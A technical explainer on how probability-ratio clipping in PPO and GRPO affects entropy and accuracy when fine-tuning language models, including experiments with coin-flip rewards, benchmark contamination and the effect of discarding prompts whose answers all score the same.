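Suppose a coin flip decides the reward for each answer. Every token is then as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one of the same size, so the average of A × ∇ log π is zero. Each update still moves the model, but in no consistent direction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that entropy should therefore stay constant on average when steps are small. Larger steps can change the average entropy even without clipping, because entropy is a curved function of the parameters.

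Suppose earlier updates on the same batch have raised a token's ratio to 1.25, and its advantage is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Clipping drops the upward push and keeps the downward one, so on average the noise pushes the token's probability down, back towards its old value. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.75, the noise pushes the probability up on average, again towards its old value.

Most tokens that reach the limits are improbable. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, after a gain of only 0.2 percentage points. A token with a probability of 0.6 can rise to 0.72, a gain of 12 points. A token with a probability above 0.833 cannot reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times its probability would be more than 1.

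The probabilities of rare tokens also change faster in relative terms. The model computes probabilities from raw scores called logits. Raising one token's logit by 0.2 increases a probability of 0.01 by 22%, but a probability of 0.9 by only 2%. Lowering a logit has a similarly uneven effect, so rare tokens also reach the lower limit first.

The upper limit therefore reduces the variety (entropy) of the model's outputs by stopping rare tokens from becoming more common, while the lower limit increases it by stopping them from becoming even rarer.

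### Splitting up the change in entropy

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a formula for these effects. Entropy, H, is the average surprise of the next token, where a token's surprise, s, is minus the logarithm of its probability. For an idealized update rule called the natural policy gradient, the change in entropy at a given position in an answer is approximately proportional to

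E[A(s − H)] + p E[A⁻(s − H) | r below the lower limit] − q E[A⁺(s − H) | r above the upper limit]

Here A⁺ is the advantage if it is positive and zero otherwise, and A⁻ is the size of the advantage if it is negative and zero otherwise. p is the probability that the current model draws a token below the lower limit, and q is the probability that it draws one above the upper limit. The omitted factor is the step size times how often the position occurs.

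The term E[A(s − H)] is the effect of the rewards without clipping. It is negative if the rewards favour tokens that are already likely under the model, which is common when the model is fairly good at the task. It is zero when rewards are random, so any remaining change comes from clipping.

The term with p represents the updates lowering token probabilities that the lower limit removes. Removing them raises entropy if the affected tokens are more surprising than average (s > H). The term with q represents the updates raising token probabilities that the upper limit removes, and removing those lowers entropy under the same condition.

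For example, suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. The entropy, which is the average surprise, is 0.56. Each rare token has a surprise of 4.61, far above that average, and the common one has a surprise of 0.11. Clipping a rare token in this example therefore has a large effect on entropy, and whether entropy rises or falls depends on which limit the token has crossed.

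The two clipping terms would cancel if they were equally large. In Park and colleagues' experiments with both widths set to 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, probably for two reasons. The upper limit is closer to the starting ratio of 1 on a logarithmic scale (0.18 away, compared with 0.22 for the lower limit). The ratio also multiplies each update, so the upward updates that clipping removes have a weight of at least 1.2, while the downward updates it removes have a weight of at most 0.8.

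### A condition on the model's predictions

Whether each clipping term is positive or negative depends on how the model distributes probability across tokens. Park and colleagues prove the signs for a model that gives one token nearly all the probability, after a single update based on a sample of that token. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and small steps, their condition requires that token to have a probability of at least about 98.7%.

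At many positions, language models assign nearly all the probability to one token. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered GSM8K problems, its most likely token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before reinforcement learning and at 86% after 360 training steps. Before such training, the share of these positions across five test sets was 76% to 86% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 50% to 70% for Llama3-70B-Instruct.

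The proof does not cover the remaining positions, where the model is less certain and entropy is higher. Experiments provide the evidence that clipping has the same effect there.

If all tokens are equally likely, each one's surprise equals the entropy, so s − H and both clipping terms are zero. Park and colleagues tested this with a randomly initialized 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose predictions are almost uniform. Clipping almost never occurred with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, so they narrowed both clipping widths to 0.02. Over 30 passes through the data with random rewards, entropy varied by 0.00004 to 0.00006, whether both limits were active or just one.

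### What happened to entropy in training

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems with coin-flip rewards. Entropy fell when the upper and lower clipping widths were both 0.2, and rose when they removed the upper limit. It also fell in small Llama and OLMo models with equal limits, and in the Qwen model when they drew rewards from other distributions. The two limits still had opposite effects on entropy when they added a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues also find that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, but argue that it provides no meaningful learning signal.

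With real rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removing the upper limit again gave higher entropy than the standard setting, and removing the lower limit gave lower entropy. But entropy fell during training even without the upper limit, because real rewards also make the model favour fewer answers. Clipping therefore only partly explains entropy collapse, in which a model becomes almost deterministic.

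Differences between whole training runs can have many causes, so Park and colleagues also ran a matched test with real rewards and AdamW, a standard optimizer. They made one update to a Qwen2.5-3B model, then made four copies of the complete training state. Each copy received a second update with a different setting, using neither clipping limit, only the lower one, only the upper one, or both. The table gives the average effect on entropy, in thousandths, over 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch.

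| Change | Other limit off | Other limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on the lower limit | +0.54 | +0.64 |
| Switch on the upper limit | −1.57 | −1.48 |

Entropy was 0.00094 lower with both limits on than with neither. The effect of one update is small, but training repeats it many times. The four copies differed only in which limits were on, so this comparison is the strongest evidence that clipping itself causes the change. The predicted signs also held for a real model and optimizer, not just for the idealized update rules in the proofs.

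### Does higher entropy help?

In a longer experiment, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition maths, running each setting three times. They measured pass@32, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 32 attempts, and mean@32, its average accuracy over those attempts. The table gives averages over four test sets, in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

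| Setting | pass@32 | mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits on | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| Lower limit off | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| Upper limit off | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by 5 points and hardly changed average accuracy, so the model solved a wider range of problems without becoming more reliable. The pass@32 gain is about 2.3 standard errors if the runs are independent, but with only three runs per setting, that is not significant at the usual 5% level.

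The gains were also uneven. On AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems, pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. On the easier MATH500, it fell from 88.3% to 85.7%, and the standard deviation between runs grew from 1.2 to 11.3 points. A spread that large suggests at least one run without the upper limit went badly wrong.

Park and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of clipping limits on the 3-billion-parameter model. Settings that produced higher entropy tended to have a higher pass@32 on GSM8K, but mean@32 showed no clear trend. Higher entropy therefore seems to help mainly when the model gets several attempts.

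### How large the distortion can be

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, derive an upper limit on how often clipping can occur. If κ is the average KL divergence between the old and updated policies and e is the width of the limits, the share of tokens that clipping affects is at most

√(2κ) / e

With e = 0.2, if the KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.0002, at most 10% of samples can have probability ratios outside the clipping range. Clipping can also distort the average update less as the policies become more alike.

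Su and colleagues note that clipping can drop updates without biasing the aggregate update. If half of the dropped updates would have raised a parameter and the other half would have lowered it by the same amount, dropping them has no effect on average. They also warn that a narrower clipping range is not automatically safer. For a given divergence, a narrower range allows clipping to drop more updates, which increases the bound on the distortion but not necessarily the distortion itself. Their theorem relies on assumptions that ordinary language-model training does not satisfy.

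Whether clipping drops an update depends on the sign of the advantage, so errors in the advantage can worsen the effects of clipping. Su and colleagues compared a slow-learning critic with a fast-learning one in an eight-step toy task. With 64 updates per batch, the interaction between critic error and clipping was about five times as large with the slow critic as with the fast one. Clipping never occurred with 16 updates per batch.

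Chen and colleagues bound the correction that the upper clipping limit adds to the objective when rewards are random, and find that it shrinks as the step size gets smaller. The bound includes a factor of one over the smallest token probability, so it may be very loose for a language model, where most tokens in the vocabulary have a probability near zero.

Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, entropy at a given position can rise or fall by at most 20% per batch. Ten consecutive falls of 20% would still remove 89% of the entropy.

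### Updates that pass the limits

Ratios can move past the limits despite clipping. Clipping applies only to the tokens in the sampled answers, but an update to one token also changes the probabilities of others. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that momentum can also carry updates past the limits. AdamW moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients. When clipping sets a token's gradient to zero, the average still contains the earlier gradients, so the parameters keep moving in the same direction.

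With the common momentum setting of 0.9, this leftover movement shrinks by about 10% per update. If a parameter had been moving steadily and its gradient then fell to zero, it would still move up to about nine times its previous step size. The clipped token provides no gradient to reverse this movement until a new batch arrives.

Rounding can also skew clipping. Many training programs round log-probabilities to a 16-bit format called bfloat16, then calculate the ratio by exponentiating the difference between two of them. Because the exponential curve bends upward, rounding errors that average to zero make the ratio too high on average. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this bias exists and report that 16-bit rounding made tokens reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often, which favours lower entropy.

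Rounding log-probabilities to bfloat16 shifts the probability ratio very little on average, although the effect has been described as strong. For a token with a probability of 0.01, adjacent bfloat16 values of the log-probability are 1/32 apart, so rounding makes the ratio too high by less than 0.0001 on average. Individual errors can reach about 3%, so the scatter may matter more than the average shift. Calculating the model's outputs and the ratios in full precision removes nearly all of the scatter and the shift.

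### Moving the limits

The best-known fix is to raise the upper limit. DAPO, a 2025 version of GRPO, keeps e_low at 0.2 and sets e_high to 0.28. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise further when they appear in good answers. A token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 before clipping stops it. If every batch moved the probability exactly to the limit, it would take 16 batches to pass 50%, compared with 22 under the old limit.

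Reports differ on how well this works. Petrenko and colleagues found that DAPO's limits kept entropy stable throughout training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, reports that the higher limit appeared to prevent entropy collapse but only delayed it. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), entropy also collapsed when fixed limits replaced limits that changed during training. Results probably vary because the limits must offset the rewards' effect on entropy, which depends on the model and the task.

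Developers can also raise entropy by making e_low smaller, which moves the lower limit closer to 1 and protects more rare tokens. But if e_low is too small, entropy can grow out of control. In Park and colleagues' tests of 15 combinations of lower and upper limits, this happened with e_low at 0.1 but not at 0.15, whichever of the three upper limits they used.

Fixed clipping limits that work early in training may be wrong later. Petrenko and colleagues' method ADAPO therefore adjusts the asymmetry of the limits during training to keep entropy near a target. Another of their methods, REPO, changes the advantages instead of the limits. Both methods require someone to choose the target entropy.

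Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, vary the upper limit by problem. If c of k answers in a group are correct, their method, GAPO, sets

e_high = e_low + (e_max − e_low) × (k − c)/(k − 1)

With eight answers, e_low = 0.2 and e_max = 0.28, the upper limit for correct answers is 1.28 when only one answer is correct and 1.21 when seven are. The idea is that rare successes on hard problems have larger advantages, so they reach a fixed limit sooner even though the model has more to learn from them.

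Jia and colleagues mostly applied this to GSPO, which clips one average ratio per answer instead of a ratio for each token. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GAPO raised average accuracy on AIME24 from 41.3% with GSPO to 44.0%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 73.3% to 76.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In another experiment, they switched a run with a fixed, higher upper limit to GAPO when clipping became frequent. The switched run then solved more problems within several attempts than the original run, which suggests that clipping had caused at least part of the decline.

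A noisy verifier could turn this strength into a weakness, because the answers that pass on hard problems are more often wrong. GAPO would let the probability of these wrong answers increase the most.

### Changing what the limits measure

Other repairs replace the ratio itself. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that ratio clipping restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives an example. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100, although only about 0.1% of the total probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the total probability, but the ratio is 0.81, which is still inside the usual limits.

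The first of these papers proposes DPPO, which measures how much the distribution over next tokens has changed. It drops an update only if this change is already too large and the update would increase it. This removes the special disadvantage of rare tokens, but *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes that the threshold is the same at every position in an answer.

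*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) addresses tokens with a negative advantage and a ratio above the upper limit. Standard clipping keeps these updates, and their weight grows with the ratio without bound. A good token in a failed answer can therefore receive a very large downward push. The paper's method limits the ratio in all four combinations of advantage sign and ratio direction. On Qwen3-4B, entropy settled at about 0.39, compared with 0.036 for GRPO. This fits Park and colleagues' analysis, since dropping downward pushes on rare tokens should raise entropy.

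A softer approach reduces an update's weight gradually as the ratio moves away from 1, which keeps some of the information in updates that hard clipping would discard.

### What clipping buys

The most direct way to avoid the bias is to make only one update per batch, so that every ratio is 1. Fontana and colleagues note that GRPO-style training still converges this way and suggest that developers may be able to omit clipping. Entropy can still fall, because real rewards favour some answers over others, but Petrenko and colleagues found that it usually falls less than when training reuses batches. The drawback is that the model must generate new answers for every update.

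When a program does reuse a batch, clipping limits a different bias. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, explains that the ratio in PPO corrects for the changed probability of the current token, but not for the changed probability of the text before it. This bias grows as the updated model diverges from the model that generated the answers.

Multiplying each token's ratio by the ratios of all earlier tokens gives an exact correction, but the product can become enormous. If 1,000 earlier tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, their product is about 21,000, so a few answers can dominate the whole update.

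Siboni measured this trade-off, without clipping, in a toy model small enough to calculate everything exactly. On a task where only the last token decided the reward, PPO's average update after a large policy change had a cosine of only 0.20 with the right direction (1 would be perfect agreement). The full correction removed the bias, but its estimates of the improvement had a mean squared error almost ten times as large as PPO's. A partial correction, which raised the product to the power 0.25, improved the cosine to 0.53 and cut the error by 32%.

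In harder scheduling tasks, a short period of correction at the start of training helped the model learn faster from heavily reused batches. Where clipping already kept the bias from reuse small, the correction made no difference or did harm.

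## What training on random rewards showed

Coin-flip rewards directly test a training method for bias. Correct and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, so the rewards contain no information about which answers are better. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a verifier that passes a share r of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones keeps r − f of the average training signal. The verifier in the filtering example passed 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so it keeps 0.85 of the signal, while a coin flip keeps none because it passes both at the same rate.

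If accuracy still improves consistently over many runs, the cause must be the training algorithm, the starting model or the way researchers measure accuracy. A single run is much weaker evidence, because random updates cancel only on average and one run's accuracy can rise or fall a long way by chance. Average behaviour, like entropy, can also shift without clipping. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this shift with the same second-derivative rule that explains why the squares of noisy numbers are too large on average. The shift can go in either direction.

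### A gain of 21 points from coin flips

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in maths. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 29.1 with true rewards. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reported early figures of 15.8 and 24.6 points. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

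Other faulty rewards also raised accuracy in the early results. Rewarding only incorrect answers raised it by 21.2 points, and rewarding any answer that put its result in a box raised it by 19.8. Unlike coin flips, these rewards depend on what the model wrote, so the model can still learn something useful from them, such as the expected format.

Shao and colleagues link the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes its solution partly as computer code without running it. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards. According to a blog summary of *Spurious Rewards*, most of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

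GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so random rewards don't favour code merely because most answers already contain it. If 10 of 16 answers contain code, coin flips on average reward five of them and penalize the other five. Slides on *Spurious Rewards* therefore attribute the bias toward code to clipping instead.

In the paper's example, a token has a probability of 0.85. Its probability can fall to the lower clipping limit but can't reach the upper one, which is above 1. Clipping therefore drops some updates that would lower the token's probability but none that would raise it. Under random rewards, this raises the token's probability on average. If the habits a model already favours consist mostly of such high-probability tokens, clipping makes those habits more common.

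Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in several ways. They switched it off, or kept the updated model identical to the one that had generated the answers, so that every probability ratio stayed at 1. Results then varied more from run to run and improved little or not at all on average. Mao and colleagues note that some runs without clipping still did well. The test supports clipping as a cause, but when runs vary this much, a small number of them can easily fail to show a real average gain.

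### Methods that follow the true gradient

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) compared four algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B models on the MATH problems. They used PPO and GRPO, along with two methods that have no clipping, RLOO and REBEL. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, which gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. REBEL adjusts the model so that differences in answer probabilities match differences in reward.

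Training with RLOO and REBEL left accuracy flat when rewards were random and raised it only when rewards were true. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably even with random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed (the number that fixes a run's random draws) and lowered it with another.

Opposite results from different seeds are evidence of larger random movements rather than a consistent direction. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of clipping, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When half of a group receives a reward, this division doubles the advantages from ±0.5 to ±1. Random advantages still average zero after the division, so it cannot by itself favour correct answers, but it can make each random step larger.

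Oertell and colleagues found a bias with a clearer direction in a much simpler problem, a two-armed bandit in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options with the same average reward. Training with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, did not favour either option, but GRPO moved the program towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start.

A small calculation shows how clipping could cause this drift. If the two options start at 70% and 30%, the rarer one's clipping limits are 36% and 24%. Reaching 36% takes an increase of 0.27 in the difference between the two options' logits, while reaching 24% takes a decrease of 0.31, so random steps hit the upper limit a little sooner. Clipping therefore blocks more increases than decreases in the rarer option's probability, and the common option gains. This shift lowers entropy, the same direction of change that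 Park and colleagues measured in language models. It raises accuracy only if the common option is the better one.

### Training without clipping

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with almost the same settings as Shao and colleagues and found nearly the reverse. Accuracy on MATH-500 often rose when they switched clipping off, and some runs with clipping got worse. They also tried narrower clipping widths of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. At both widths, some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones all ended at roughly 70%.

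Clipping was also rare, affecting about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. Chen and colleagues calculate from these figures and their other settings that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction that the upper limit makes to it. They therefore think clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

This calculation is less decisive than it looks, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the large unclipped part changes sign between updates and mostly cancels, while a small correction could keep the same direction. If each update combined a random step of 17 units with a constant push of 1 unit, then after n updates the random steps would typically add up to 17√n units and the push to n units, making the two equal after about 290 updates. The runs without clipping are therefore better evidence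 than the bound.

Entropy changed much more predictably than accuracy, falling in runs with clipping and rising in runs without it. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to how unevenly the model spreads its probability. For a choice between two options, they calculate that unclipped random updates raise entropy on average if one option has a probability above 82.4%, and lower it otherwise. They applied the same measure to 500 training problems, sampling 64 answers to each, and found the answers uneven enough for entropy to rise on 358 of the problems.

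Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy fell and in others where it rose. On a harder set of training problems, from past AIME competitions, clipping lowered entropy, but accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Lower entropy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain in accuracy.

Clipping did clearly make training more stable. Without it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers) improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients became extremely large and its accuracy dropped sharply.

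Differences in set-up may explain some of the disagreement among the three groups. Chen and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a box, and Shao and colleagues did not. Oertell and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens and used half the batch size and one-fifth the learning rate. A random walk with smaller steps drifts less, so the flat curves Oertell and colleagues found might not stay flat at the higher learning rate.

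### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues noticed that models which already did well on the training problems gained more from random rewards. The distilled Llama model improved more than the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did. On the AIME problems, QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama model improved steadily early in training, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores had fluctuated.

Their explanation starts from a group of G answers, of which c are correct. True rewards would give the correct answers a total of

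c(G − c)/G

above the group average. Random rewards give them zero on average. Chen and colleagues call the difference between the two totals damage. Its mean is c(G − c)/G and its variance is a quarter of that. For 16 answers with 8 correct, the mean damage is 4 and the standard deviation is 1. With 14 correct, the mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.66. They argue that stronger models suffer less damage and are therefore more likely to improve.

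But damage here means a loss compared with training on true rewards, not compared with no training. A model that is right 14 times out of 16 loses less because it had less to gain from true rewards. With random rewards, the average push towards correct answers is zero for both strong and weaker models. The formula is also symmetric, so a weak model with 2 correct answers out of 16 suffers as much damage as the strong one with 14. The account can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models than in models near 50%, but not why accuracy should rise.

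Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of a model's answers determines the effect of training on random rewards. They used one version of OLMo-2-7B saved at the end of its main pretraining and another saved slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of a more selective mixture that included maths problems. Each version generated a set of answers, and the researchers then trained both versions on each set with identical coin-flip rewards. The table shows accuracy on 200 newly generated arithmetic word problems, over 16 runs per row.

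| Answers written by | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and the same rewards, so the difference must come from something about the model itself, not from the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward. This result leaves Chen and colleagues' analysis incomplete but does not refute it, because that analysis concerns models that train on their own fresh answers.

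The runs were also more uneven than the averages show. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. A low starting score makes such an imbalance more likely, because a model at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain 86.5. Because accuracy cannot fall below zero, large random changes can raise the average even when they favour neither direction.

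### Memorized problems and misleading starting scores

Much of the gain on MATH-500 may be due to contamination, meaning that test problems were in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered only 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that its training data included MATH-500 problems.

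Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorized. True rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. In Wu and colleagues' completion test, the model correctly completed the text of 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none of the 2025 problems.

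A separate problem is that the starting score depends on the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when they wrapped each question in the official chat template, the fixed text that marks a conversation. Random-reward training mostly brought the model back to the accuracy it already had without the template. In the slides on *Spurious Rewards*, adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards did.

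If an unsuitable prompt makes a model perform well below its real ability, many different changes could bring its performance closer to that ability, and even random updates might produce one of them. This would also help explain why successful runs ended at a similar accuracy regardless of the clipping width.

Contamination and low starting scores explain how much a model can gain from training on random rewards, but not why the training changes it. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot be the main cause because the distilled Llama model also improved, but this argument is weak, since they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the Llama model it started from and the model it learned to imitate. The newly generated problems in Mao and colleagues' study are a better test of whether contamination is the main cause.

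### Gains on new problems, with almost no clipping

Mao and colleagues trained 37 saved versions of OLMo-2-7B with random rewards, using eight runs for each. Early versions hardly improved with any reward. In the version saved at the end of main pretraining, true rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. In the version saved 5 billion tokens later, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average. Four of those eight runs ended with accuracy between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four changed little on average.

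That version was the best of 12 from the later stage of training. The 12 versions' average changes ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. Quoting only the top result would therefore overstate the effect through the winner's curse. Choosing the best run has the same problem. A researcher who trains eight models on coin flips and keeps the one with the best test score has used correct answers to select the model, even though training didn't use them. Mao and colleagues calculate that this choice adds at most three bits of information, but even one bit is enough to pick a good model over a useless one.

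The gains did not need clipping. Mao and colleagues made only one update per group of answers, so probability ratios stayed very close to 1. In an early set of 55 runs, no token's ratio left the range from 0.8 to 1.2, yet some runs with random rewards still improved. In the later experiments, at least one token's ratio left that range in only 0.24% of steps.

These runs did not test random rewards alone, because the training objective also contained a small term that lowered the probability of the sampled tokens regardless of reward. The term's effect would have averaged out to zero if the program had sampled from the model's full distribution, but the program left out the least likely tokens. The term could therefore push the model in a consistent direction, even though it did not depend on which answers were correct.

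In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every evaluation of all 32 runs. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with eight runs per condition.

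The model cannot have learned arithmetic from random tokens and coin flips, so it probably learned to respond differently to the instruction, for example by giving a complete answer within the 96-token limit. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model was combining skills it already had, but they accept that it may only have learned to produce answers more reliably.

### Is clipping the cause?

Researchers broadly agree that clipping changes entropy, as Park and colleagues showed in a matched test. The evidence that clipping causes the accuracy gains is much weaker. It comes mainly from Shao and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-Math, a model whose MATH-500 scores are unusually easy to raise. Clipping is not necessary for a gain, since Chen and colleagues found gains without it on the same model and benchmark, and Mao and colleagues found them on a different model and new problems. Clipping may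 still make gains more frequent by strengthening habits that happen to work. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, consider the question open.

Random rewards do not always help Qwen models. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards for a share of the problems. With 40% reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. With 50% reversed, which leaves no average signal, the model did not learn.

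A decisive test would compare runs with and without clipping from the same starting model, on new problems and with far more seeds. If final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of six runs has a standard error of 5.8 points. In the OLMo runs in which accuracy rose sharply for half the models and barely changed for the other half, the standard deviation was about 28 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 10-point effect of clipping would take over 100 runs per group.

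Developers can use random rewards as a control even without knowing why they raise scores. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 ICML conference recommends testing new training methods on several model families and comparing them with spurious rewards. If a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 20 points, and rewards assigned by coin flip raise it as much in the same set-up, the gain is not evidence that the new reward taught the model anything.

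## Dropping prompts whose answers all score the same

A group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no effect on a GRPO update, because every advantage in it is zero. Training programs either ignore such groups or replace them, so which groups a model learns from depends partly on chance. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that this can make a model learn too little from hard prompts. Their theorem about the remaining groups is correct, but it does not show that the average update is biased.

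### Silent groups

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent if all its answers score the same. For a prompt with a true success rate of p and a group of G answers, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight answers, the probability that all score the same is 43% at a success rate of 0.1 and 0.8% at 0.5. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. On average, all answers would score the same in 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64.

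Silent groups waste computing time and make updates noisier, because fewer groups contribute to each update. *DAPO* (2025) therefore introduced dynamic sampling, which discards silent groups and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of groups with both right and wrong answers. Adding this to a system that already had several other improvements raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight did not improve accuracy and required substantially more computation.

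### What the remaining groups look like

Suppose a model's true success rate on a prompt is 0.1. In 1,000 groups of eight answers, it writes about 800 correct answers out of 8,000. About 430 groups contain no correct answer and drop out. The other 570 contain all 800 correct answers among about 4,560 answers, so their average score is about 0.176.

The general formula for the average score in mixed groups is

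(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

This is higher than p when p is below 0.5, lower than p when p is above 0.5, and equal to p at 0.5. For an easy prompt with a success rate of 0.9, it is 0.824.

Yang and colleagues define an answer's true advantage as its reward (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) minus the true success rate. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward instead, so in the example with a success rate of 0.1, advantages in mixed groups are on average 0.076 too low. The error shrinks quickly with larger groups and less extreme success rates. It falls to 0.023 with 16 answers at the same success rate, and to 0.018 with eight answers and a success rate of 0.3.

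The figure of 0.076 averages over correct and wrong answers, which the dropping affects very differently:

| Answer | True advantage | Average over all groups | Average over mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Wrong | −0.100 | −0.088 | −0.168 |

A correct answer's advantage is 0.1125 too low, almost entirely because the average that GRPO subtracts from each answer's reward includes that reward. Dropping silent groups contributes very little, since a group with a correct answer is silent only if the other seven answers are also correct, and the chance of that here is one in ten million. Dropping these groups mainly affects wrong answers, raising their average penalty from 0.088 to 0.168.

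Yang and colleagues also looked for the error in real data. They took 50 problems from the MATH dataset on which a model had given exactly one correct answer in eight, and had the model answer each one 128 times. Its success rate was below one in eight on 24 of them, and on 15 of a similar set of 50 problems from another dataset. They present these as cases where a small group underestimates a correct answer's advantage. But in both sets, the success rate on most problems was at least one in eight. They also selected the problems by their score, whereas the theorem concerns repeated groups of answers to the same problem, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the theorem.

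### Does the error reach the average update?

Let bᵢ be the average reward of the other G − 1 answers in answer i's group. A line of algebra gives

rᵢ − group average = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − bᵢ)

where rᵢ is answer i's reward. The model draws its answers independently, so bᵢ does not depend on answer i. Subtracting such a number has no effect on the average update, because the gradient of an answer's log-probability averages zero over the model's own answers. The expected update for the prompt is therefore

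(G − 1)/G × ∇p

where ∇p is the true gradient, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. With eight answers, the factor is 7/8 for every prompt, hard or easy, and a slightly higher learning rate would offset it.

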